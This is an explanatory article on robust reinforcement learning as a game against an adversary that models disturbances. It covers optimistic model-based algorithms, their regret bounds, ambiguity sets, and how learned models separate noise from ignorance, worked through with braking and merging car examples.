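# Robust reinforcement learning as a game between an agent and an adversary: optimistic model-based methods and their regret bounds

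## Learning to act when the dynamics are unknown

Robust reinforcement learning concerns agents in environments that something else also influences, such as other drivers, changing road friction, or someone who wants the agent to fail. One approach treats this outside influence as a second player, the adversary, and looks for the policy that performs best against the worst-case adversary. The agent usually doesn't know at first how the environment responds, so it has to learn this from data while it acts. The algorithms for doing so grew out of earlier ones for a single agent with no adversary.

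### States, policies and models

As an example, the agent could be a car learning to brake at a stop line. Its *state* is its speed and its distance from the line. It picks an *action*, how hard to press the brake, and a tenth of a second later it is in a new state. Each step also brings a *reward*, a number given by a rule that the designer sets. The rule might give a large penalty for rolling over the line and a small one for throwing the passengers forward. A *policy* π is a rule that gives an action for every state. An *episode* is one approach to the line, after which the car goes back to the start. The *horizon* H is the number of steps in an episode, which is fifty if an approach takes five seconds. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Chance makes the return vary from run to run, so the agent tries to maximise its expected value.

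What links one state to the next is the *dynamics*, a function f. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, write the link as

sₕ₊₁ = f(sₕ, aₕ) + ωₕ

where s is the state, a the action and ω random noise, such as bumps in the road. A problem of this kind is a *Markov decision process*: the next state depends on the current state, the current action and chance, and on nothing earlier. The condition is stricter than it looks. If hot brakes grip less, the temperature of the brakes has to be part of the state, or the description is wrong.

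An engineer who knows the dynamics f can compute a good policy without driving the car. Reinforcement learning addresses the case where f is unknown. Model-based methods do this by repeating three steps. The car drives one episode with its current policy and records the state, action and next state of every transition. The method then fits a model of the dynamics to all the transitions so far. Finally, it searches for a better policy inside the model, where a crash does no damage, and the car uses that policy in the next episode. Model-free methods skip the model and adjust the policy, or estimates of future reward, directly from experience. They need less computation, but researchers generally expect them to need more data, according to the survey by Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. On physical machines, data is harder to obtain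 than computation. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, used a model-based method to teach a real radio-controlled car a fast parking manoeuvre in 20 episodes.

The planning step needs care because the model only has data from places where earlier policies went. If the agent plans on the model's best guess, and that guess makes an untried manoeuvre look bad, the agent never tries it and the guess never improves. Curi and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated pendulum that a motor has to swing upright. The agent was rewarded only near the top and penalised for motor effort. When the penalty was large enough, an agent that planned on the average prediction left the pendulum hanging at the bottom.

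### Regret

To compare ways of exploring, theorists add up what the learning cost. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true dynamics, π* the best policy available, and πₜ the policy that the agent used in episode t. The *regret* after T episodes is

R(T) = Σ [J(π*) − J(πₜ)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Every term is zero or positive, so regret never goes down. Its rate of growth matters most. If an agent always uses a policy that is worse than the best by 0.2, its regret grows linearly, as 0.2·T, and its average loss per episode stays at 0.2. If regret instead grows as 10√T, it is 100 after 100 episodes, or 1 per episode, and 1,000 after 10,000 episodes, or 0.1 per episode. Regret is *sublinear* when R(T)/T goes to zero, and this is the usual formal test of whether an algorithm learns to act optimally.

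Curi and colleagues gloss sublinear regret as meaning that the performance of the chosen policies converges to that of the best one. Strictly, only the average does. An algorithm with sublinear regret may still produce a terrible episode now and then, as long as such episodes become rare enough. For a braking car that is not a small print matter. (With an adversary present, theorists use *robust regret*, which scores each policy by its return against the adversary that is worst for it.)

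### Optimism

A simpler example than the car is a repeated choice between two options with unknown average payoffs. From its data, the agent estimates option A at 0.5 ± 0.1 and option B at 0.4 ± 0.3. An agent that acts on its best estimates picks A. If A is worth 0.5 and B 0.65, which the error bars allow, it loses 0.15 per round on average, and playing A will never correct the mistake because it gives no information about B.

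An optimistic agent compares the upper ends of the ranges, 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, and tries B. Either B is good and the agent gets high payoffs, or the payoffs are low and the estimate for B falls while its error bar shrinks. Once that estimate is, say, 0.35 ± 0.15, its upper end is 0.5 and the agent goes back to A.

If every range contains its option's true value, the best option is worth no more than the upper end of its own range, which is no higher than the upper end of the range for the option the agent picked. The loss from one choice is therefore at most the full width of the chosen option's range. That width shrinks with each try, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tries. By adding up the widths, Belomestny and colleagues show that the regret over T rounds with K options is of order √(KT), leaving out constants and logarithms. They also analyse testing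 every option equally often and then committing to the winner, for which their bound grows as T to the power 2/3. Over a million rounds, T to the power 2/3 is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

The case for planned exploration is much stronger in problems with many steps. A standard example, which Belomestny and colleagues work through, is a chain of S states with a reward only at the far right. The agent starts at the left, each step to the right usually succeeds, and an episode is just long enough to reach the end. An agent that sees no reward and so picks left or right at random needs on the order of 2^S episodes to reach the far end even once, or about a million with twenty states. An agent will deliberately take the whole sequence of steps to the right only if it plans on the assumption that there may be a reward at the end.

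### UCRL2: optimism about the dynamics

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called UCRL2, for problems with a finite number S of states and a finite number A of actions. Unlike in the braking car example, the agent never goes back to a start, so T counts single time steps instead of episodes, and the benchmark is the best achievable average reward per step. UCRL2 divides time into stretches during which the policy stays fixed. Jaksch and colleagues call these stretches episodes, but "phases" is less confusing. Wei, Hong and Lu (2017) use that word in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, where they extend UCRL2 to two players.

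At the start of each phase, UCRL2 counts the number of times N(s, a) that the agent has tried each action a in each state s, and how often each next state followed. It uses the observed frequencies of the next states as its estimate p̂ of the transition probabilities.

Around each estimate it then draws a confidence region. The region contains every probability distribution p for which the absolute differences from p̂, summed over all next states, come to at most

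d(s, a) = √(14 · S · log(2At/δ) / N(s, a))

where t is the current time step and δ is the probability of failure that the user will accept. Four times as many visits halve the radius. A similar interval covers the rewards. All the Markov decision processes that fit inside the regions together form the *plausible set*, and with high probability the true one is among them.

In the optimistic step, UCRL2 jointly picks the policy and the model from the plausible set that give the highest average reward. The set contains infinitely many models, so Jaksch and colleagues let the agent choose the transition probabilities as if they were part of its action. That merges all the plausible models into one big decision process, which can be solved with a standard planning method, value iteration. In each iteration, the algorithm finds the best probabilities by adding d/2 to the probability of the most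 valuable next state and taking the same amount away from the least valuable ones. For example, if the estimates for braking now are 60% for stopping in time, 30% for rolling slightly over the line and 10% for skidding, and d = 0.2, the optimistic probabilities are 70%, 30% and 0%.

The agent then follows the resulting policy until it has used some action in some state as often within the phase as in all earlier phases together. The count for that action in that state has then doubled, and UCRL2 plans again. This rule keeps replanning rare, which matters because each change of policy can add to the regret. With ten states and two actions, a million steps contain at most 372 phases.

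Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

S, A, T and δ are as before. The *diameter* D is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair. It appears in the bound because a wrong move can land the agent in a bad region from which it needs up to D steps to return. If there is no way back, as when a car is wrecked on its first attempt and never gets another, D is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Episodes with a reset remove this problem, and the horizon H replaces the diameter in the bound. For an episodic version of the algorithm, Belomestny and colleagues give a bound of order H²·S·√(A·T), where T is again the number of episodes.

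The proof follows the two-option argument. Because the true process is in the plausible set, the predicted reward is at least about as high as the best achievable one. The regret is therefore at most the gap between the predicted and actual reward. That gap comes mainly from the error in the transition probabilities, which shrinks as √(S/N), multiplied by the largest difference in value between states, which is at most D. Summing over all visits gives D·S·√(A·T), up to the logarithm.

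Jaksch and colleagues also show that for any algorithm there is some problem on which its expected regret is at least 0.015·√(D·S·A·T), so growth with √T is unavoidable in the worst case. Their upper bound is larger than this by a factor of √(D·S), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (2020) narrows the gap by using tighter confidence regions, which reduce the leading term to √(D·Γ·S·A·T), where Γ is the largest number of next states that can follow any one action. The theorem is useful for showing how regret scales, but its constants are too large for estimating training time. For ten states, two actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.05, it guarantees an average loss per step below 0.1 only after about 130 billion steps.

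It also assumes that the rules of the environment stay the same. Jaksch and colleagues handle changing rules by restarting UCRL2 on a fixed schedule. If the environment goes through ℓ different sets of rules, the regret grows as ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3), which is still sublinear for a handful of changes. But if the rules keep changing at a steady rate, as when friction varies from one second to the next, ℓ grows in proportion to T and the bound becomes linear, so restarting no longer gives a useful guarantee.

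### Why continuous problems are harder

UCRL2 depends on visiting the same state many times, but a car is almost never at exactly the same speed and distance twice. One remedy is to divide the state space into cells and count the visits to each cell. *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2013) does this for states between 0 and 1, assuming that nearby states behave alike. With ten intervals per variable, the braking car has 100 cells, while a robot arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, has 10^14.

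The alternative is to learn f as a smooth function, with a prediction and an error bar for every state and action. The plausible set then consists of all functions f̃ that stay within the error bars everywhere, and the optimistic choice is

πₜ = argmax over π of [ max over plausible f̃ of J(f̃, π) ]

where J(f̃, π) is the expected return of π if f̃ were the true dynamics. On paper this is the same step as in UCRL2. In practice the trick that made it easy is gone. In the finite problem, the expected value of the next state is linear in the transition probabilities, so the best ones come from sorting a short list, one state and action at a time. In the continuous problem the unknown is an entire function. Its output at one step is also its input at the next, H times over, so the return depends on f̃ in a tangled, non-convex way, and a search that climbs uphill can stop on a poor local peak.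 Curi and colleagues call the joint problem intractable in general, and add that planners designed to find a policy for one given model do not generally solve it.

Sukhija and colleagues plan with the average prediction and add a bonus to the reward wherever the error bars are wide, which avoids the search over models. They prove that this too gives sublinear regret under regularity assumptions on f. Curi and colleagues keep the joint search but treat the choice of model as an extra, imaginary input to the planner, called a *hallucinated control*, so that ordinary planners can be used again. This adds one input for each state variable, so planning for the braking car, which has one pedal and two state variables, involves three inputs.

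## Treating a disturbance as a player

In the previous section the braking car had the road to itself, and the road never changed. Real friction varies from one stretch to the next, and other drivers cut in. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the successor to the 2020 paper on hallucinated controls, write such influences into the dynamics as a second action:

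sₕ₊₁ = f(sₕ, aₕ, āₕ) + ωₕ

The agent still chooses the brake pressure a, and the adversary chooses ā, which could be the friction under the tyres during that tenth of a second. The adversary has its own policy π̄, which gives an action ā for every state, so the expected return J(f, π, π̄) depends on both policies. The learner looks for

π* = argmax over π of [ min over π̄ of J(f, π, π̄) ]

The inner minimum is the *robust value* of π, its expected return against the adversary that is worst for it. If one braking policy earns 10 on a dry road and 2 on ice, and another earns 7 and 6, their robust values are 2 and 6, so the second policy is more robust. This is a *zero-sum Markov game* because the adversary loses whatever the agent gains. The formula is useful even when there is no hostile opponent, because a policy that does well under the worst friction the adversary could pick does at least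 as well under any other friction in that range.

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, call the second influence *exogenous*. Here the word means only that the agent does not control ā. It often also implies that the agent has no effect on the influence, but in this case ā may respond to the agent's policy. In their example, a car merges into a busy lane. If it pushes in, another driver may block it, and if it hesitates, others may speed up and close the gap.

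### The order of moves

Suppose the agent picks one of two lanes and the adversary blocks one of them. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its lane is free and 0 if it is blocked.

| | Adversary blocks left | Adversary blocks right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 0 | 1 |
| Agent goes right | 1 | 0 |

If the agent commits to a lane first, the adversary blocks that lane and the agent gets 0. If the adversary commits first, the agent takes the other lane and gets 1.

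The agent can do better than 0 by randomising if the adversary knows the probabilities but not the outcome. If the agent goes left with probability p, it gets 1 − p on average when the adversary blocks the left lane and p when the adversary blocks the right. The adversary picks the smaller number, so the agent's best choice is p = 1/2, which guarantees an average of 1/2. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gets the same value in an example where the adversary tries to guess the agent's action. If the adversary sees which way the car is turning before choosing a lane to block, randomising doesn't help and the value is 0 again. The value is also 0 under the definitions in Curi et al. (2021), because their policies map each state to a single action.

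A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies such that neither player gains by changing its own policy alone. The lane game has no Nash equilibrium in fixed choices, because one player can always gain by switching. If both players toss a fair coin, neither can improve, and the agent gets 1/2 on average, whichever player announces its policy first. By the minimax theorem, the maximum of the minimum equals the minimum of the maximum when players can randomise. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) states the corresponding result for Markov games with finitely many states and actions.

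In a *Stackelberg* game, a leader commits to a policy and a follower chooses its best response. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that this fits robust learning better, because engineers fix the agent's policy before it faces disturbances in the world. When the minimax theorem holds, the order of moves doesn't affect the game's value. With neural networks, however, the return is a bumpy function of the network weights, and the two orders generally give different values, as in the lane game without coins.

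Curi and colleagues' goal has the Stackelberg form, though they don't use the word. The final policy has to do well against its own worst adversary, which moves after seeing that policy. Using the adversary that is worst for the optimal policy π* would be a weaker test, because a flawed policy may have a different weakness. For example, an agent that always goes left looks perfect against an opponent that happens to block the right lane, even if it would fail against one that blocks the left.

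### Three kinds of adversary

Curi and colleagues apply one algorithm to three settings that earlier work had treated separately.

The most general adversary has its own actions, which don't have to resemble the agent's. For example, it can set the friction at every step and make the road slippery exactly when the car is fast and close to the line. Curi and colleagues call this the adversarial-robust setting.

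In the action-robust setting, which Tessler, Efroni and Mannor introduced in 2019, the adversary interferes with the agent's own controls. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) writes out a version in which the environment receives a weighted average of the two actions:

executed action = (1 − α)·a + α·ā

The weight α is known and limits the adversary's power. With α = 0.1, if the agent requests 80% brake pressure and the adversary requests none, the brakes apply 72%. In another version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. Curi and colleagues suggest this kind of adversary for changes in the machinery, such as worn tyres or wrong tyre pressure.

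A parameter-robust adversary chooses a fixed value for a parameter such as the car's mass. Its policy takes no state as input, so it can't make the car heavy at one moment and light at the next.

An agent with a memory could learn such a fixed number from experience, much as a driver notices a heavy load after braking once. An example from Grand-Clément shows how much this can help. A system has two states, and at each step the agent bets on whether it will stay in its current state or switch. The reward is 0 for a correct bet on staying, 1 for a correct bet on switching, and −1 for a wrong bet. The adversary permanently fixes the probability that the next state is state one, whatever the current state. The best policy without memory loses 1/3 per step in the worst case. A policy that records one observed state, then always bets that this state comes next, loses at most 1/4 per step. The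 policies of Curi and colleagues depend only on the current state, so they lack this advantage unless the designer includes some record of the past in the state.

### From control theory to reinforcement learning

Control engineers have long used *H-infinity control* to design for the worst disturbance. The disturbance can be any signal, and the controller has to keep the resulting error small relative to the size of that signal. Başar and Bernhard's textbook on the method treats it as a dynamic game between controller and disturbance. The classical methods start from a known model, as Bemporad, Borrelli and Morari did in 2003 when they solved a problem of this type for linear systems.

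Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. In these games, the joint actions of two players determine both the payoff and the next state. Michael Littman brought them into reinforcement learning in 1994 as Markov games, a framework for learners that face other decision-makers.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, joined the two lines of work. They started from the idea that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. If the real floor is rougher than the simulated one, for example, the difference acts roughly like a force on the robot's feet against the direction of motion. They trained a second neural network to apply forces that make the robot fail, instead of listing everything that could differ between simulation and reality. This adversary applied a two-dimensional force to the foot of a simulated one-legged hopper, and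 pushed on the torso and both feet of a running two-legged robot.

The agent and the adversary take turns training, starting with the agent, and each improves for some iterations while the other's policy stays fixed. Pinto and colleagues chose a learning adversary because an agent that always meets the same disturbance may learn to counter only that one. They also gave the adversary what they call "super-powers", since it doesn't have to be physically realistic and can change the mass or the friction directly in a simulator.

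Their method needs a lot of experience because neither player explores in a planned way. Curi and colleagues addressed this by learning a model of f with both actions as inputs. Researchers also still draw on control theory. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) uses the same kind of game but bases its method on the ratio of cost to disturbance.

### Noise and false readings

The formula contains both noise ω and the adversary's action ā, which affect planning differently. Noise doesn't depend on the policy, and the agent only cares about its average effect. Suppose a driver refuses to yield in 1% of merges, and the resulting crash reduces the return by 100. If refusals are noise, they lower the expected return by 1. If the adversary can choose to refuse, it does so every time, and the agent must plan for the full loss of 100. In the lane game, a driver who always picks the left lane still averages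 1/2 when the obstacle lands in either lane by chance, but gets nothing against an adversary. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that when the environment chooses at random instead of against the agent, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process.

Another line of research gives the adversary control over what the agent sees. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes a version in which the agent receives a false state s̃ that differs from the true state s by at most ε in each coordinate. The agent acts on s̃, but the next state and the reward follow from s. If the speedometer shows 45 km/h instead of 50, the car brakes too late, although the road and the brakes are unchanged.

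This adversary can only provoke actions that the policy would take in some nearby state, so a policy that acts the same across the whole neighbourhood is immune. The training methods that Andam and colleagues analyse penalise policies whose actions change a lot within the neighbourhood. Acting consistently would not help against ice, which makes the car slide however steadily the policy brakes.

### Ambiguity sets around a nominal model

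Robust Markov decision processes describe a changeable environment without a second action. The designer starts from a *nominal model*, such as a simulator, and defines an *ambiguity set* of all transition models within a distance ρ of it. The agent maximises its return under the worst model in the set.

In *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) measure the distance by adding up the absolute differences between probabilities, as UCRL2 does. With ρ = 0.2, the worst model in the earlier braking example lowers the chance of stopping in time from 60% to 50% and raises the chance of skidding from 10% to 20%. This reverses UCRL2's optimistic step, but the radius here represents a possible difference between training and deployment, so more training data doesn't reduce it.

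Finding the best policy is NP-hard for general ambiguity sets, so nearly all of this work assumes some form of *rectangularity*. A set is (s, a)-rectangular if the adversary can choose the worst case separately for every state and action. It is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose separately for every state, but must choose jointly for all actions in that state. In the lane game, an (s, a)-rectangular set lets the adversary block whichever lane the agent picks, so the value is 0. In an s-rectangular set, one choice of blocked lane applies to both actions, so the agent can guarantee 1/2 by randomising. This is why a deterministic policy is always good enough in the (s, a) case but not in the s case.

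In the online setting, the agent learns by acting in the nominal environment, but its regret is measured in robust values. Dong and colleagues gave the first regret bound for this setting, which grows as √K over K episodes. Learning can be hard because the worst model may lead the agent to states it never reaches in the nominal environment. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) constructs a pair of problems with a bad state of this kind. No algorithm can learn from nominal data what to do in that state, so its regret on at least one of the two problems grows at least in proportion to ρ·K. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses a similar construction for games with several players.

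Dong and colleagues assume that every nominal transition has a positive probability, which rules out unreachable states. But their bound doesn't depend on how small that probability is. If it is one in a billion, the agent will almost certainly not see the bad state in a million episodes, and the argument for linear regret still applies over those episodes. The bound therefore seems too low for problems with very rare transitions.

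Later papers address the problem in several ways. *ORVIT* (2025) measures distance by the χ² and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, under which the worst-case model can't reach states that are impossible under the nominal one. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) includes the difficulty in its bound as a visitation ratio C, which is large when states that are rare in training are visited often in the worst case. Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, let the agents collect data from transition models inside the ambiguity set, not just from the nominal one.

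| Work | Distance | Regret over K episodes, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Absolute differences, (s, a)-rectangular | S·H²·√(A·K) |
| Dong and colleagues | Absolute differences, s-rectangular | S·A²·H²·√K |
| *ORVIT* | χ² | H²·√((1 + ρ)·S·A·K) |
| *ORVIT* | KL | (H²·exp(H²)/ρ)·√(S·A·K/P), where P is a smallest transition probability |
| *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* | KL | H·√(C·S·A·K), times a factor that grows as ρ shrinks |
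| Gai and Shi | Total variation, several players | d·A·H²·√K, where d is the number of features and A the largest action set of any one player |

All of these bounds are sublinear in K, but some are too large to be useful as numerical guarantees. For a fifty-step braking episode, the factor exp(H²) in the KL bound of *ORVIT* is e^2500. Earlier bounds for robust games with several players grow with the number of joint actions, which is 100,000 for five players with ten actions each. Gai and Shi's bound depends instead on the number of actions per player, which is ten in this example.

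Other work replaces the count of states with a more general measure of complexity. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) uses a "robust Bellman–Eluder dimension", which roughly counts the independent ways a candidate value function can be wrong. Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, extend this approach to an agent that faces both a strategic opponent and an uncertain environment. Their regret is the best achievable value minus the return of the pair of policies that the algorithm produced. They point out that low regret doesn't show that the pair is close to a Nash equilibrium. In the lane game, an agent that always goes left has a regret of −1/2 per round when paired with an opponent that always blocks right, although the agent's robust value is 0.

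### Can an ambiguity set describe a driver who reacts?

Ganguly and colleagues argue that ambiguity sets suit passive errors, such as the gap between a simulator and reality, but are "fundamentally inadequate" when the other side adapts to the agent's policy. Their example is a driver who blocks an aggressive merge.

A robust Markov decision process takes the minimum over models after the policy is fixed, so the worst model can differ from one policy to another. Dong and colleagues describe the problem as a zero-sum game against nature. Grand-Clément traces this observation to the first paper on the subject, by Satia and Lave in 1973, and explains how the order of play depends on the uncertainty set. With an (s, a)-rectangular set, the agent picks an action, then nature sees it and picks the transition probabilities. With a convex s-rectangular set, the two choose at the same time. In *Policy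 Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model*, Li, Ren and colleagues build an algorithm on the same idea, treating the perturbation as an opponent and looking for a Nash equilibrium.

The two-player model can easily be turned into an ambiguity set. For each state s and action a, the set contains the distribution of f(s, a, ā) + ω for every ā that the adversary could choose. Picking a distribution from this set is the same as picking ā, and the driver who blocks the merge is one of the options. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (2024) uses a similar model, in which the adversary sees the state and the action and then picks the distribution of the disturbance. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) converts games in which the players take turns into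 robust decision processes. In the other direction, *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) shows that if the ambiguity set is a polyhedron, the adversary only needs to choose among its corners, so it has finitely many actions.

For (s, a)-rectangular sets, the value is the same whether the adversary chooses its model once, as nature does, or reacts from moment to moment, as a driver does. Once the agent's policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where remembering the past brings no benefit. In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) check all nine combinations of agents and adversaries that use the full history, the state and the time, or the state alone, and find that the same dynamic programming equation holds for all nine in the (s, a)-rectangular case. The equation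 can fail for other sets, typically because the agent can learn something about an adversary that has to stay consistent, as in the betting example.

Ganguly and colleagues are right about the ambiguity sets that people normally use. Suppose the other driver yields 95% of the time in the nominal model. A driver who never yields is then at a distance of 1.9 from that model, and the largest possible distance is 2. A ball of that radius around every transition would also allow the brakes to fail 95% of the time. In the two-player model, the designer can specify that drivers may block but brakes still work. A designer could build an ambiguity set with the same structure, but it would then be the two-player model in different notation.

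The other real difference is the data the agent learns from. If the drivers in the nominal environment always yield, the agent never finds out what happens after a block. In Curi and colleagues' scheme, the learner also chooses the adversary's policy during training and carries it out, for instance by changing the surface that the car brakes on. This avoids the problem of unseen states, but it requires a test track or a simulator where the learner controls ā. Gai and Shi's sampling scheme is a step toward the same goal.

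### How strong should the adversary be?

Critics often object that planning for the worst case makes the agent too cautious. If the adversary may do anything, the safest choice for a car is not to drive. Huang and colleagues add that a zero-sum adversary is rewarded for creating situations that no agent could handle, from which the agent learns nothing. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) attributes poor driving policies in its tests to an adversary that had become too strong.

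The usual reply is that the designer decides what the adversary can do. Pinto and colleagues, for example, set a maximum force. At zero force their method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with unlimited force the adversary can always prevent the agent from completing the task. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes tuning the adversary's strength until the agent meets real resistance but can still perform as well as before. The weight α sets this strength in the action-robust setting, and the radius ρ sets it for an ambiguity set.

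The limits set on the adversary strongly affect the agent's policy. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.7, 33 metres if it is 0.3, and 98 metres if it is 0.1. If the adversary may lower friction to 0.3, a robust policy has to start braking about 33 metres before the line, even on a dry road. If the designer also allows 0.1, it has to start almost 100 metres away, which would be sensible on black ice but absurd in a city in summer. The theory doesn't determine which range is right. Wang and colleagues similarly note that a weak adversary misses changes the agent will meet, while one that is too strong prepares it for things that won't happen. So the reply works, but it leaves whoever sets the limits responsible for choosing them well, and the guarantee covers nothing outside them.

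Limiting the adversary at each step can still leave it too strong, because the worst case can happen at every step. A designer can instead give the adversary a budget, such as two icy patches per approach, and include the remaining budget in the state so that the problem remains a Markov game.

Huang and colleagues change the adversary's goal instead. Their adversary maximises

w·(−agent's return) + (1 − w)·(best return that any agent could get in this environment)

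With w = 1, the adversary is the usual zero-sum one. With w = 1/2, it looks for environments where the agent's return is furthest below the best possible return. Suppose every agent gets 0 in one environment, while in another the current agent gets 0.2 and a perfect agent would get 1. The zero-sum adversary picks the first, since 0 is less than 0.2. With w = 1/2, the first scores 0 and the second scores 0.4, so the adversary picks the second, which the agent can learn from. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and a policy that does well in it has no guaranteed return in the worst environment.

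## Separating noise from ignorance in a learned model

The learner is uncertain about the dynamics f, and even if it knew f exactly, the noise ω would make the next state uncertain. Curi and colleagues treat these two kinds of uncertainty differently in planning, so their model has to estimate each one separately.

### Noise, ignorance and the adversary's choice

*Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the environment that more data doesn't remove, such as the effect of bumps in the road. *Epistemic uncertainty* is ignorance about the dynamics, which shrinks as data comes in. For example, if a car has never braked on wet leaves, its learned model has no data on how well the tires grip them. After fifty tries, the model can predict the average grip quite accurately, but the bumps still jolt the car as much as they did on the first try.

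The adversary adds a third kind of uncertainty. In a tenth of a second, full braking slows the car by about 2.5 km/h if the friction coefficient is 0.7, and by about 1.1 km/h if it is 0.3. Even if the learner knows this relation exactly and the road has no bumps, an adversary that sets the friction can make the loss of speed anything between those figures. More data doesn't narrow the range, because it only improves the learner's knowledge of what each choice does. The adversary's past choices don't predict its next one, because it moves after seeing the agent's policy. The effect doesn't average out either, as with the driver who refuses to yield.

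| | With more data | Over many steps | In planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Stays | Averages out | Take the average |
| Ignorance | Shrinks | Can push the same way every time | Compute the best and the worst case |
| Adversary's choice | Stays | Can push the same way every time | Take the worst case |

To separate noise from ignorance, the model has to take the adversary's action as an input. If the adversary changes the friction, for example, and the engineers don't record it, the model can only fit those changes as noise, and the planner will average over them.

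### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* makes predictions by comparing a new input with past ones. Here an input z consists of the state and both players' actions. A function called the *kernel*, k(z, z′), says how similar two inputs are, for example 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they have little in common. For each state variable, the model computes a mean and a variance:

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

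σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(z)

The vector y lists the next values that the agent observed, k(z) lists the similarity of z to each past input, the matrix K holds the similarities of the past inputs to one another, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of past observations, in which those with inputs similar to z generally count most. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap, so that ten nearly identical observations don't count as ten independent ones, and λ allows for noise, so that the mean doesn't follow the noise in each observation. In the second formula, k(z, z) is the variance before any data, and the other term is how much the data reduces it.

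The variance σ² therefore measures only ignorance. If the agent has tried the same input n times and no others, the formula reduces to λ/(n + λ). With λ = 0.25, σ² is 0.2 after one try, 0.024 after ten and 0.0025 after a hundred. If 0.25 is also the noise variance, the next observation remains just as noisy as before. At another input whose similarity to the first is 0.5, σ² never falls below 0.75, however often the agent repeats the first one. (In their proofs, Curi and colleagues set λ to the number of state variables times the horizon, not to the noise variance.)

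The formula for σ² doesn't contain y, so with a fixed kernel, the error bars depend on where the agent has been and not on what it saw there. Surprising observations don't widen them. Gaussian processes are also slow on large datasets. An, Hou and Du (2025) report in *Disentangling Uncertainties by Learning Compressed Data Representation* that training time grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long.

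### Ensembles of neural networks

A *probabilistic ensemble* handles more data and more complicated dynamics. It consists of several neural networks, each of which outputs a mean mᵢ and a noise variance vᵢ for the next state. The networks start from different random weights and train on different resamples of the data. They should agree where data is plentiful. Elsewhere nothing forces them to, so disagreement is a sign of ignorance. By the law of total variance,

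total variance = average of vᵢ + average of (mᵢ − m̄)²

where m̄ is the average of the means. The first term is the noise and the second is the ignorance. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) uses the sum to replace the whole ensemble with a single Gaussian distribution, but planning with optimism and pessimism needs the two terms separately.

For example, suppose five networks predict 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, each with a noise variance of 0.04. The mean prediction is 1.1. The squared deviations from it are 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0 and 0.04, so the epistemic variance is 0.02 and the total variance, including noise, is 0.06. The epistemic standard deviation σ is √0.02, or about 0.14. If the learner allows for errors of up to two standard deviations, the true mean plausibly lies within 0.28 of 1.1, between 0.82 and 1.38. An optimistic or pessimistic planner may choose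 any mean in that range, but it can't choose the value of the noise.

Five networks are a small sample. Without the one that predicts 1.3, the epistemic variance would be 0.0125 instead of 0.02.

### The calibration condition and the plausible set

The theory needs error bars that contain the truth. Curi and colleagues call a model *calibrated* if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(s, a, ā) − μ(s, a, ā)| ≤ β·σ(s, a, ā)

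for every state variable, every state, every pair of actions and every episode at once. The factor β, which was 2 in the example, sets how many standard deviations the error bars extend. The *plausible set* contains every function f̃ that satisfies the inequality in place of f. If f is 1.3 in the example, the condition holds at that input, because 0.2 is less than 0.28. If f is 1.5, the true dynamics lie outside the plausible set and the guarantees no longer apply.

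This condition is much stricter than calibration in the everyday sense. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and the other 30% don't count as errors. Here the condition fails if f falls outside the error bars for even one combination of state and actions. It also concerns f itself, which nobody can observe without noise.

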